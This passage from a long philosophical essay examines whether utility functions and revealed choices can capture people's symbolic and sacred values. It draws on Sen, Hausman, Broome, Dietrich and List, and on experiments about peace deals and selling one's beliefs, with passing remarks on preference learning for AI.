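Gul and Pesendorfer wanted to protect economics from objections based on brain scans and psychological experiments. Commenting on an early version of their essay, Econlib (2006) agreed that results in one field can't refute a theory about something else, but objected that they came close to making economics a separate subject by definition. Schipper (2009) argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because some of its content can't be revealed by any general choice procedure.

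Dietrich and List also object that the first claim doesn't support the second. Archaeologists' only evidence is pots and other remains, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist could use only purchases as evidence for a theory about what the buyer wanted.

### Sen on commitment

Amartya Sen had raised a more basic difficulty in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). Samuelson wanted axioms about choice that did not rely on the idea of preference. Sen argued that economists found these axioms plausible because they already thought of choices as expressing a preference; they had not established them by observing shoppers. Hugo's case supports Sen's argument. Someone who knew nothing of Hugo's motives would have no reason to expect him to buy the same gift at both sets of prices, unless they assumed he was choosing according to how much he liked roses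 and truffles.

Sen's essay also discusses the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which Ruth cooperated. Suppose two players care only about their own payoffs but follow a social rule of acting as if they cared about each other's. Both cooperate, and each gets a higher payoff than if both had pursued their own. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would wrongly conclude that they cared about each other's payoffs.

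In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people. If the thought of someone being tortured makes you feel ill, and you act to stop it, you are acting from sympathy, and your own welfare improves when the torture ends. If the thought doesn't make you any worse off, but you believe torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. When you act from commitment, you may choose something you expect to leave you worse off than another available option. What you choose may therefore differ from what is best for you, though economists usually treat the two as the same.

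Ana's refusal could be of either kind, and it would look the same to the dealer. The replica might make her miserable, so she is better off without the deal. Or she might expect to soon forget the difference and enjoy the $500, but refuse out of duty to her father.

One can object that Sen defines preference too narrowly. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, takes a preference to be a comparison that includes everything the person considers relevant, duties as well as pleasures. In that sense Ana prefers to keep the watch whichever story is true, and people who act from commitment still choose what they prefer. But preference in this sense is no longer tied to welfare. Fanciullo argues in *On Sense and Preference* that the word has two senses, one closely connected only with choice and the other only with welfare. An economist who confuses them will conclude that Ana is better off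 for having refused, when the evidence shows only that she refused.

### Hausman on belief

Even in the broad sense, a preference doesn't determine a choice by itself. A shopper who likes tuna and hates anchovies picks up a tin of anchovies because she thinks it is tuna, although a tin of tuna at the same price is beside it. By the rules of revealed preference, she has shown that she likes anchovies at least as much as tuna.

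Let a be the probability, in her opinion, that the tin she takes contains tuna, and b the probability that the tin she leaves does. If each tin must contain one or the other, and she strictly prefers the tin she takes, then

(a − b) · [u(tuna) − u(anchovies)] > 0.

This holds if she likes tuna better and thinks the first tin more likely to contain it, or if she likes anchovies better and thinks the first tin less likely to contain tuna. From her choice, we can infer only that the two differences have the same sign. To find out which fish she likes better, we need to know what she believes, and we can't learn both from this choice. Inferring beliefs and desires together is also a large problem for IRL.

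Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks they were right to want testable theories but wrong to believe this required them to avoid mentioning subjective states. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a full spoonful of wasabi that he has mistaken for avocado cream. Anyone who inferred from this that Sam likes wasabi would probably predict his later choices badly, so the faulty inference matters even to an economist interested only in behaviour.

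A behaviourist can reply that beliefs are part of the circumstances of a choice. Preferring tuna would then mean choosing it when one believes it is tuna. Beck cites Francesco Guala's answer that this brings back the psychological concepts behaviourists set out to eliminate. Including beliefs also undermines the claim that choices are the only evidence economists need. One can still hold the narrower claim that a preference is a pattern in choice, but one has to include beliefs when describing that pattern.

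Beliefs matter particularly for symbolic desires, because an object's symbolic value can depend on facts that nobody can see in it. Suppose Ana's brother secretly sold their father's watch years ago and gave her a good copy. She would refuse the dealer's offer just as firmly. An economist who described the options as they really were would record that she prefers one copy to another copy plus $500.

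### The argument from scientific practice

Sen's and Hausman's objections show that economists need to know more than what people chose. They don't prove that preferences are real states of mind, since one could treat both preferences and beliefs as convenient fictions. Dietrich and List argue for the stronger conclusion from the way scientists normally work:

1. The best economic theories of decision-making contain functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs.
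2. In any normal science, if the best theories in an area require something to exist, we should provisionally accept that it does, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.
4. So we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

They draw a comparison with electrons. Physicists see only the traces that electrons leave, such as trails of droplets in a cloud chamber, but few people doubt that electrons exist.

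The argument depends mainly on its second premise. A critic could instead require only that a theory be right about what we can observe, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls empirical adequacy. Dietrich and List reply that scientists don't pick and choose among the things their best theories require. A critic could also doubt that economic theories deserve as much trust as particle physics, especially since people's choices so often violate the theories' axioms. Dietrich and List allow for idealisation, as when a physicist simplifies the shape of a planet, but their argument gives little reason to believe in the preferences these theories contain to someone who thinks the theories are badly wrong about how people decide.

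Mentalists can also point out that economists use preferences to explain choices. If Ana's preference for the watch is just her choosing it, then "she kept it because she preferred it" means only that she kept it because she kept it. A behaviourist may answer that the preference is a pattern covering many choices, so citing it adds something to a report of one choice. Beck responds with an example of Thoma's, about someone who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings, to stay calm. If we watched her only on ordinary days, "she ranks coffee above tea" would accurately summarise the choices we saw but would be false as an account of what produces them, so a mentalist would have a reason to look for the missing condition. Attributing a taste for truffles to Hugo is the same kind of error.

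If we accept the argument from scientific practice, we can conclude that Ana has a real preference for keeping the watch, but not that this preference has anything to do with her father.

### Prediction and welfare

The behaviourist's best reply is that the utility function is meant to predict choices, not to report desires. A florist deciding how many roses to order can forecast demand just as well without knowing whether Hugo is devoted or merely showing off. Dietrich and List quote a concession from the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who accepts Milton Friedman's case for models that ignore the underlying process if we only want to explain and predict choices within a limited range fixed in advance.

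Outside that range, prediction becomes harder. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, describes his argument that a theory which defines utility by choice has only limited predictive power and can't explain why people choose as they do. To predict new choices from observed ones, economists usually pick a family of utility functions and estimate which member fits best. The function r + 4t comes from a simple family, and it failed as soon as roses became more expensive than truffles. Still, a behaviourist can treat this as an ordinary forecasting error and look for a better function without having to talk about devotion.

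The reply fails when someone uses the function to decide what is good for Hugo. Suppose truffles are still the more expensive gift, and a subsidy halves both prices, from (1, 2) to (0.5, 1). The function predicts that he will now buy six truffles instead of three, and he does. Six truffles would have cost him $12 at the old prices, so an economist who used the function to measure benefits would value the subsidy to Hugo at an extra $6 a week. But Hugo wanted to show his devotion by giving the more expensive present, and he was already doing that. If that is all he wants, he has gained little or nothing, and the estimate of his welfare is wrong even though the prediction was correct. The function's success at forecasting therefore can't justify using it to measure benefits.

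Economists routinely use preferences in this second way. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* says that standard practice in neoclassical economics is to judge outcomes mainly by whether they satisfy preferences. Thoma (2020) describes the temptation to treat the attitudes behind the preferences in an economic model as the ones that make up a person's interests. Even Gul and Pesendorfer leave room for a thin kind of welfare economics, which assesses whether an arrangement is Pareto efficient. They can define efficiency entirely in terms of choice. An arrangement is efficient if no one could get something they would choose over what they have without someone else getting something they would reject in favour of what they have. But anyone who recommends an arrangement because it is efficient in this sense also needs a reason why people should get what they would choose.

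In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira mentions two common reasons for deferring to people's choices. One is that choices are a good guide to a person's well-being, and the shopper with her anchovies shows why this depends on what she believes and wants. The other is that we should respect people's choices because their lives are their own. The second reason suits a behaviourist much better. The dealer can accept Ana's refusal out of respect for her, without knowing what the watch means or whether keeping it will make her happier.

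This kind of respect is enough as long as Ana makes the decision herself. It helps much less when someone else has to decide for her, such as when the assistant chooses between two repairers for the watch, because Ana has not chosen between them.

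## Putting meaning into the description of the options

Hugo's purchases violate GARP if the options are described as roses and truffles, but they are consistent if the options are described as "the more expensive gift" and "the cheaper gift". Decision theorists often represent symbolic desires in this way. If someone cares about what an act stands for, the theorist includes that meaning in the description of the outcome and gives the outcome a number, as we did with Ana's "keep father's watch".

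### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes a dinner guest who likes apples. When the fruit basket reaches her with one apple in it, she takes nothing. If it had held two, she would have taken one. The first choice implies that "nothing" has more utility than "apple", and the second implies the reverse. No utility function over these two options can represent both choices, which together violate Samuelson's weak axiom.

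Most of us know guests who will take one of two apples but not the last one, because that would be greedy. If we include this in the description of the options, we can assign a utility of 2 to taking an apple and leaving another, 1 to taking nothing, and 0 to taking the last apple. Both of the guest's choices then have the highest utility available.

Sen used such cases to argue, more radically, that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. A guest who cared only about eating would be inconsistent if she chose this way, but a polite guest making the same choices would not be.

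Redescription can handle more than table manners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the character of an act can be a feature of all its possible outcomes. If Ana thinks that selling the watch would be disloyal, then disloyalty is part of every outcome of selling it, however much she enjoys the money. Nozick's point that an act's meaning may depend on the alternatives can be handled by including them in the description. "Keeping the watch after refusing $50,000" and "keeping the watch after refusing $500" are then two different outcomes, each with its own utility.

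The encyclopedia treats Allais's problem similarly, by distinguishing an ordinary $0 from the $0 someone gets after turning down a sure $2,400. If utility otherwise equals dollars, and regret makes the second $0 as bad as losing more than $900, people's usual choices are consistent with expected utility theory.

### A function that fits everything

The trouble is that nothing so far limits what can go into a description. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows how to remove this cycle, or any other, by splitting A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The person then prefers the first of these to B, B to C, and C to the second, which is an ordinary ranking of four outcomes.

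Filipović's investor Herb shows that redescribing the options makes it too easy to count preferences as consistent. Herb wants only a high return from his shares, but he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He explains that he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If we treat buying Fiat over Volkswagen and buying Fiat over Renault as different options, Herb's preferences become consistent.

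We can take this to its limit. Let S be the set of options someone has on a particular occasion, and c(S) the one she chooses. If we describe each outcome by both the option and the occasion, we can define

u(x, S) = 1 if x = c(S), and 0 otherwise.

This function assigns 1 to exactly what she did and 0 to everything she could have done instead. It fits the polite guest, Herb, and someone who decides everything by flipping a coin. No outcome occurs twice, so no two choices can conflict. For the same reason, the function implies nothing about what she will do next.

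The philosopher John Broome argued in 1991 that if we may distinguish between outcomes without limit, anyone's preferences can satisfy the requirement of transitivity. It is then rather uninteresting that a utility function can represent Ana's loyalty to her father, because such a function can represent any pattern of choice.

One possible limit is to balance fit against simplicity, as the encyclopedia mentions. "The more expensive gift" accounts for all of Hugo's purchases with a single feature, while the function above needs new outcomes every week. Observers probably reason like this much of the time. But they can only compare descriptions that have occurred to them, and the simplest may be wrong. An economist who saw Hugo only in weeks when truffles cost more would find "he likes truffles" at least as simple as the true explanation.

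### Which differences may count?

Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to turn down the mountains to stay at home. If it really is cowardly, then staying at home is worse when the alternative was mountaineering than when it was Rome. Maurice may then count these as two outcomes, so his preferences are no longer cyclical. Herb presumably may not treat a Fiat share as a different outcome when Volkswagen is on the list, since Volkswagen's presence doesn't make the Fiat share any worse.

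By this rule, we can distinguish Ana's watch from the replica if it is rational to prefer a watch because one's father wore it. Adams, who thinks that people who love the good have a reason to express that love, might well agree. An economist who thinks that two physically identical watches must be equally good would disagree and record Ana's refusal as a mistake. They would write different utility functions for Ana because they disagree about ethics, even if they agreed about everything she did and felt.

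That makes Broome's rule a poor guide to what people want, whatever its merits as an account of rationality. Nozick's hand-washer cares whether washing stands for removing guilt, even if he has no good reason to. An observer who can't distinguish washing as a symbol of removing guilt from washing off dirt will not understand what he wants.

It is also hard to say which differences pass the rule's test. Filipović imagines a second Maurice, who would watch a documentary about mountains at home and feel silly doing so after refusing to visit real ones. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse, we have to decide whether Maurice is right to let a rejected alternative affect him in this way, which is the question the rule was meant to answer.

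James Dreier offered an alternative in 1996 that leaves ethics out. He lets people split outcomes as they like but requires their preferences among the resulting outcomes to be transitive, even between outcomes they could never choose between. The polite guest prefers taking an apple when another is left behind to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple. By transitivity, she must also prefer taking an apple when another is left behind to taking the last one. She can never face that choice, because if the host offers her both apples, neither is the last. But she can imagine having each and say which she would like better. Dreier calls this a non-practical preference. If she lacks it, her preferences aren't transitive, so transitivity still constrains her after the outcomes are split.

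Filipović replies that Herb can easily pass this test. Someone who likes a Fiat when the alternative is a Renault, but loathes it when the alternative is a Volkswagen, will also say that he prefers a Fiat offered with a Renault to a Fiat offered with a Volkswagen. Dreier's rule therefore excludes people who haven't thought through their account of their preferences, but it doesn't exclude people whose account is complete and silly.

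An observer who wants to learn desires from choices faces a further problem. Choices can't provide the evidence Dreier asks for, because the preferences concern pairs of outcomes that nobody could be offered together. The observer has to ask the guest, and a strict behaviourist cannot say that the guest has these preferences.

Filipović recommends that we stop splitting the options more finely and accept that rationality does not require transitivity in every domain. We could then say that the guest is sensible and that no utility function over apples fits her. This is honest, but it abandons the defence that redescription was meant to provide.

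### Outcomes in impossible places

Adding meaning to outcomes also causes a more technical difficulty. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive a person's probabilities and utilities from her preferences. In his theory, a state is a way the world might be that she can't control, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. Her preferences have to cover every possible assignment, including those that no real act would produce. Broome called this the Rectangular Field Assumption.

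Savage also required an outcome to be equally good in every state. The encyclopedia's example is a drink of lemonade, which is better on a hot day than on a cold one. To meet this requirement, we have to describe the outcome as "lemonade in hot weather". But then the theory requires the person to have preferences about an act that gives her lemonade in hot weather if the day turns out to be cold.

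Ana's case has the same structure. In one state the watch in her drawer was her father's, and in another it never was. "I keep this watch" is much better in the first state, so we have to replace it with "I keep this watch, which was my father's". Savage's theory then requires her to rank an act that gives her this outcome even if the watch was never his. The more of an object's history we write into the outcomes, the more of these impossible acts we create. This problem especially affects symbolic desires, because they often depend on history.

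Decision theorists have ways around the problem. Dreier argued that nonsensical acts matter less than they seem to, and someone who can form non-practical preferences might be able to rank them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that essentially Savage's result requires only two different acts, each of which has the same outcome in every state. For Ana, these might be gaining $100 whatever happens and gaining nothing whatever happens.

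Jeffrey's theory avoids impossible acts because it ranks only propositions that the person thinks might be true, so we can describe Ana's situation as she sees it. But we can then usually infer less about her probabilities and desirabilities from her preferences. Two sets of probabilities and desirabilities can fit the same preferences even if they differ on which of two propositions she thinks is more likely. We may need separate evidence about her beliefs to choose between them.

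### Wedgwood's challenge

A more sweeping objection is that there may be nothing for the utility function to measure. On a broadly Humean view, a rational choice maximises expected utility, and utility measures how strongly the agent prefers some things to others, whether or not they are really better. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, argues that no ordinary kind of preference can play this part:

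- **Liking.** Someone can like a friend's company for its wit and dislike it for its cruelty. Such feelings are partial and often conflict, even in a rational person, so they don't add up to one consistent ranking.
- **Choosing.** Whether someone would choose A over B can depend on what else she could have, and one fixed number for each option can't reflect this.
- **Judging to be better.** These judgements will satisfy the axioms if they are expectations of how good each option is. But then expected goodness is what guides a rational person's choices, and we no longer need a measure of preference.

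His argument about choice concerns someone deciding between a career in the army and a career in the church, who thinks neither is better and would accept either. If she is also offered the same army career with $500 more in salary, she rules out the worse-paid army career but still finds the church acceptable. So with three options she chooses the church over the original army career, although with two she had no preference between them.

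We could split the outcomes again, and distinguish the army career when it has one alternative from the army career when it has two. Wedgwood replies that this destroys the method of measurement. To construct a utility function, we need to put the same outcome into many different lotteries and see how the person ranks them, which we cannot do if the outcome can exist only in one choice situation.

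Wedgwood is right about outcomes tied to a single menu, but his careers example has a better solution, which uses a method he discusses himself. If a person's ranking has gaps, we can represent it by several utility functions and let her choose any option that comes top under at least one of them. Suppose one function gives the army 10, the better-paid army career 11 and the church 5, while another gives them 10, 11 and 15. If only the original army career and the church are available, each comes top under one function, so she may choose either. If the better-paid army career is also available, she may choose it or the church, but not the original army career. These are the choices Wedgwood describes, and we get them without changing any option's utilities between situations.

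This reply requires us to stop equating preference with choice. She takes the church and rules out the original army career, but neither situation shows that she prefers the church to that career. A mentalist can accept this and add that the strength of a preference may be a real psychological fact for which choices are only evidence. Wedgwood grants that someone with this view does not need to derive utility from choices by a representation theorem.

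Wedgwood would still ask which mental state a preference is. Hausman answers that it is a comparison covering everything the person considers relevant, which seems to Wedgwood to be just a judgement of value. But Ana can rank keeping the watch above $5,000 without believing that keeping it is better in any sense that would concern anyone else. If so, her ranking is not just an estimate of goodness, and a utility function still has something to measure.

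The polite guest is still a difficult case. We can describe the outcome as "taking the last apple" without mentioning a particular menu, since the guest can take the last apple when there are also pears. But if the host raffles the last apple and the guest wins it, taking it is no longer greedy, so using a lottery to measure the outcome's utility changes what the outcome means.

### Three explanations of one refusal

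Even if we can solve these problems and give each description of the watch its own utility, an observer still has to work out which description explains Ana's behaviour. Consider three utility functions, each representing a different reason for preferring the original to the replica. For simplicity, assume that each reason can be valued in dollars, and that the watch's having belonged to her father affects neither how it feels nor what it would sell for.

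| Function | Why the original is better | Advantage over the replica | Offer of $500 | Same offer if it was never her father's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | It feels better on her wrist | $600 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Resale | It would sell for more | $800 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Father | Her father wore it | $10,000 | Refuses | Accepts |

All three functions predict the refusal that the dealer saw. If he offers $1,000, the comfort and resale functions predict that Ana will accept, and the father function predicts that she won't. But raising the offer tests how strongly she prefers to keep the watch, not why. A comfort function with an advantage of $10,000 would predict the same refusals as the father function at every price. We would find that function absurd because we know that few people pay that much for a comfortable watch, but we didn't learn this from Ana's choices.

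News about the watch is a better test. Suppose Ana finds a receipt proving that her father never owned it. The watch's advantage over the replica is still $600 under the comfort function and $800 under the resale function, but it drops to zero under the father function. Only the father function predicts that she will now take the replica and the $500.

If she does, the observer has learned something about her reasons, but less than the table suggests, because she may have had all three. Let c, r and f be the dollar values she places on comfort, resale and her father's ownership. Her refusal shows that c + r + f is at least 500, and her later acceptance shows that c + r is at most 500. Both hold if c and r are 0 and f is 10,000, but also if all three are 200. So her father's ownership made the difference, but it might have been worth only $200 to her. To measure f, the observer would need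 to know the highest offers she refused before and after the news, and larger offers may change what refusing means.

The observer also had to suspect that the watch's history mattered to Ana before checking for it. Someone whose list of outcomes included only comfort and resale would have no reason to ask who had owned the watch. If Ana found the receipt and sold the watch, that observer would think her tastes had suddenly changed. An engineer who chooses which features a reward function can depend on risks the same mistake. Psychologists who ask people to value an object and its perfect duplicate have at least guessed that the object's history might matter.

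### Finer than any outcome

Even with the father function, we can't tell exactly what Ana wants. She may want to be loyal to her father, or she may have promised her brother never to sell "Dad's watch", a promise that the receipt would make irrelevant. Both explanations predict every choice in the table.

One of Philip Pettit's objections in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* (1991) is that people can desire properties as well as prospects, while decision theory deals only with prospects (reported in Phillips-Brown, *What does decision theory have to do with wanting?*, 2021). For example, keeping the watch is a single prospect, but it has the properties of being loyal and of costing Ana $500. She wants to keep the watch because doing so is loyal, and despite the cost. A utility function over prospects combines the loyalty and the cost into one number.

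Jeffrey's theory lets us turn a property into a prospect, such as "I do something loyal", and give it a number, but that number is an average over the ways the prospect could come true. Suppose Ana thinks that, if she keeps her father's watch, there is a 90% chance it will keep its original parts and a 10% chance that a repairer will replace nearly all of them. She values the first result at 10,000 and the second at 100. The desirability of "I keep my father's watch" is then 0.9 · 10,000 + 0.1 · 100 = 9,010. An assistant that took this number as the value of keeping the watch in any condition would accept a repair that replaced nearly all the parts in order to save her $320.

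Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue that ordinary desires are selective in this way. Millie says she wants to drink some milk, but the only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she doesn't drink it. People are disposed to do what they believe will fulfil their desires, so if any way of drinking milk would fulfil Millie's desire, she should be disposed to drink the spoiled milk. She isn't, so her desire must be for only some ways of drinking milk.

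Millie does want milk, although one could object that she really wants fresh milk and has spoken loosely. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her with Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris and tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. If someone corrects her, Brigitte has to take it back. Millie doesn't have to take anything back when someone points out that she wants fresh milk, since she wants milk as well. She is more like a man who lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, and truthfully says that he lives in Paris, though he could have been more specific.

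Ana's "I want to keep my father's watch" is probably true in the same way. She might not have what she wants if the watch stays in a bank vault forever, or if she keeps it only because the dealer withdrew his offer. We can add these conditions to the description of the outcome as we discover them, but we can't work them out from her original words.

A ranking also doesn't show which of its items a person wants at all. Phillips-Brown imagines someone whose kidnappers will kill two people unless he shoots one of the two. He prefers shooting one to letting both die, but he wants neither. By contrast, someone drawing a ticket from a hat can want the $50 ticket and want the $100 ticket even more. Phillips-Brown concludes that wanting something is closer to finding it good enough than to ranking it first, and that what counts as good enough varies with the conversation. If we chose a utility function's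 zero point for convenience, the function doesn't show which options are good enough.

### Preferences built from properties

If desires are for properties, we could put the properties into the model directly. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, do this by treating preferences as the result of two other things. One is the set of properties that motivate a person at a given time, which they call her motivational state, M. The other is a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. She likes option x at least as much as option y if and only if

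the properties in M that x has rank at least as high as the properties in M that y has.

They illustrate this with cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. Suppose that a person ranks "sweet and healthy" above "healthy", "healthy" above "sweet", and "sweet" above having neither property. When both properties motivate her, she prefers a healthy, unsweetened cake to a sweet, unhealthy one. When only sweetness motivates her, she reverses that preference. When neither property motivates her, she is indifferent between all the cakes. Her preferences change with her motivational state, but the weighing relation behind them stays the same.

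The model's two structural conditions are that a person is indifferent between options that share all the properties motivating her, and that her preference between two options doesn't change if she begins to care about a further property that neither has.

For Ana, we might rank "was my father's" above "comes with $500". She then keeps the watch as long as both properties motivate her. The model can also represent the guest's manners because, as the encyclopedia explains, properties can describe how an option relates to its context. Being the last apple is such a property, so we can say that it discourages the guest without pretending that she faces a different fruit.

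This comes much closer to describing what a desire is for. Two people may make the same choices for different reasons, and the model can record the difference by giving them different motivating properties, even when those properties apply to exactly the same options. Dietrich and List imagine an election in which the candidates aged at least 50 are exactly those with at least 25 years of political experience. Two voters might rank the candidates identically, one because she cares about age and the other because he cares about experience. Similarly, "was my father's" and "was a gift from my mother to my father" may both be true of the original watch and false of every other watch Ana could have.

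But we can never work out which voter is which from choices among those candidates. We would need a young candidate with long experience, or an old one with none. Ana's case would need a corresponding watch, which her family history may not provide. Dietrich and List show that a person's preferences determine the weighing relation for every pair of property combinations that her options can present together. Their result, however, takes as given both the properties and her preferences in each motivational state. The model also faces the old problem of triviality if we let anything count as a property, including "being what she chose on Tuesday".

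Measuring may even change which properties matter to a person. Dietrich and List mention the social scientist Richard Titmuss's 1970 comparison of unpaid blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States. It suggested that people who attend to payment can lose sight of the good their donation does. In the model, the money enters the motivational state and displaces the charitable property. A dealer who keeps talking about dollars might have the same effect on Ana. She might stop considering her father during the conversation, sell the watch, and regret it on the way home. Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to explain which properties motivate a person, and when.

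## Experiments on symbolic and sacred values

Ana's refusal alone doesn't show what the watch means to her, or whether a bigger offer would change that. Experimenters can learn more by changing what a choice stands for while keeping its material terms fixed. They can also add money to an option and see whether people like it less.

### Peace deals with and without money

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises they read about, and some rejected any such compromise however much it would benefit their people. The researchers called this second group moral absolutists. It included 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students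 and roughly 80% of the refugees.

Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. Settlers in one experiment saw one of these:

- **Plain deal.** Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no Palestinian refugees, and there are two states.
- **Deal with money.** The terms are the same, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
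- **Deal with a symbolic concession.** The terms are the same, and the Palestinians give up their claim that refugees have a right to return to Israel, which is sacred to them.

Israel takes in no refugees under any version, so the symbolic concession has little practical value.

The money made non-absolutists less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Absolutist students reacted the same way when Israel offered each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years in a deal that gave up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. In a second experiment with settlers, the added benefit was a life free from war and terrorism, which also made absolutists more hostile.

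The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect, roughly halving the odds that students would feel intense anger and disgust at the deal and cutting the odds of intense support for violence among settlers to a quarter. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would work, so better prospects for peace probably don't explain the change.

Suppose we describe each deal only by its material terms, such as the land given up and the money received. If more money is better, adding money to a deal must raise its utility, and absolutists should oppose it less. If we instead let utility fall as money rises, we would expect the same people to turn down pay rises.

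A utility function over meanings avoids this problem. If giving up land for peace has a utility of −10, selling it has a utility of −16, and the money itself is worth 2, then the deal with money gets −16 + 2 = −14, which is lower than the plain deal's −10. If giving up land while the other side also gives up something sacred has a utility of −6, the function correctly ranks that deal first, the plain deal second and the deal with money last.

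Such a function can have more content than one that assigns 1 to whatever a person does. Ginges and colleagues predicted both effects before they collected their data. They expected money to make a concession look like a sale, and a matching sacrifice to make it look fair. The results could have refuted these two assumptions, but they held up in several deals and three populations. However, we can infer only the order of the utilities from the surveys, not whether selling is worth −16 or −160.

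Nobody in these surveys had to accept or reject a real deal, and people who are furious about an offer sometimes take it. Each participant saw only one version, so no individual ranked a deal with money below the same deal without it. Participants might also have taken the offer of $100 billion as a sign that the deal was otherwise bad. But non-absolutists were less opposed to the deal when it included the money, so this explanation requires that only absolutists read the offer that way.

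### Sacred or strategic?

People who want a high price for their land have an incentive to call it priceless. In earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with American students and unrealistic scenarios, participants gave up supposedly absolute commitments fairly easily, and some psychologists concluded that these values were only "pseudosacred". If so, people who claim such commitments are hiding a price, and a utility function over material terms would fit their choices.

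Someone who is hiding a price seems to have little reason to get angrier when the offer improves, unless the anger is meant to bring a still better offer. That tactic is plausible for a negotiator, but less so for a refugee answering a survey. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, stress that their research group surveyed random samples of the populations involved, whereas earlier work had relied on self-recruited American students.

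The researchers also interviewed leaders, whose answers are harder to interpret. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review of this research, quotes Ramadan Shallah, who led Palestinian Islamic Jihad, telling them in 2009 that he would never accept a state of Israel, but a hard bargainer would say the same. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman, Ghazi Hamad, who said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for 1948, "then we can talk about negotiating" over the right of return. Perhaps the apology mattered more to him than any material term, or perhaps he was asking for something easy to grant before asking for something harder.

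Ginges and colleagues don't think that sacred values are infinitely valuable. People trade one sacred value against another, and absolutists in the surveys became less hostile when their adversary gave up something sacred. Ranking land above everything else would therefore misrepresent an absolutist's values. Absolutists would trade the land for some things, but offering them money for it changes what giving it up means.

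We could rule out bargaining more convincingly if people had nothing to gain by bluffing. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, came close to creating this situation. They asked 43 adults to choose one statement from each of 62 pairs. Some pairs were trivial, such as being a Coke drinker or a Pepsi drinker, and others concerned belief in God or willingness to kill an innocent person. For each answer, participants then named a selling price from $1 to $100 or refused to sell, and rolled dice to get a number from 1 to 100. If the roll was higher than their price, they received the rolled amount in dollars and had to sign a document stating the opposite of their answer.

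Since the dice determined the payment, participants gained nothing by exaggerating their asking price. A participant who would really accept $30 but asked for $60 would miss any payment between the two. Participants put 59% of their answers up for sale on average and refused to sell the rest. When the researchers asked again 6 to 14 months later, participants gave the same answer on 96% of the items they had refused to sell.

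Participants gave up much less money by refusing than it appears. Each participant's final payment was the average over all the items, so an answer that would have earned $50 added only about 80 cents to it. However, the instructions told participants to value each item between $1 and $100, and many may not have thought about the averaging. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher limit would have made little difference, because asking prices became rarer towards $100, but the experiment did not test whether participants would turn down a sum such as $10,000.

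The researchers had scanned the brains of 32 participants reading the statements, before the participants knew about the sale. Statements that a participant later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. The temporoparietal junction had also been more active in choices that participants explained by right and wrong than in choices they explained by costs and benefits. Earlier studies had linked the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex to recalling rules. Berns and colleagues concluded that people process sacred values as rules rather than as utilities.

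That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The temporoparietal junction also helps people work out what others believe, so activity there doesn't prove that someone is consulting a moral rule. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, two of the regions where the researchers most expected to find utility, did not respond significantly more to the answers people were willing to sell.

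Later researchers scanned the brains of supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* reports that when participants said how willing they were to fight and die for each value, regions linked to calculating costs were less active for sacred values than for other values. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, warns that studies like this chose participants for their extreme views, which limits what we can infer about anyone else.

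Even if people do follow rules, a utility function can represent their refusals by giving each answer they wouldn't sell a value above the highest offer. Gul and Pesendorfer would therefore see nothing in the scans for economists to explain. A mentalist would be more interested in the scans, because if people follow rules, the function predicts their refusals without describing how they reached them.

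### Votes that cost almost nothing

An experimenter can also make a choice very unlikely to have material consequences, as voting already is in large elections, instead of adding money to it. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued in 1993 that voters weigh the result they want against what they want to express, and that expression tends to matter more to them when one vote is unlikely to change the result. Tyran and Wagner (2016) call this the low-cost theory in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*.

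Suppose a new tax to help the poor would cost Nora $10,000. She would rather it failed, but expressing solidarity with the poor by voting for it is worth $1 to her. If she has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, voting for the tax has an expected cost of $10,000 / 1,000,000, or one cent, so she votes for it. On a small committee where she had an even chance of deciding the result, the same vote would have an expected cost of $5,000, so she would vote against the tax.

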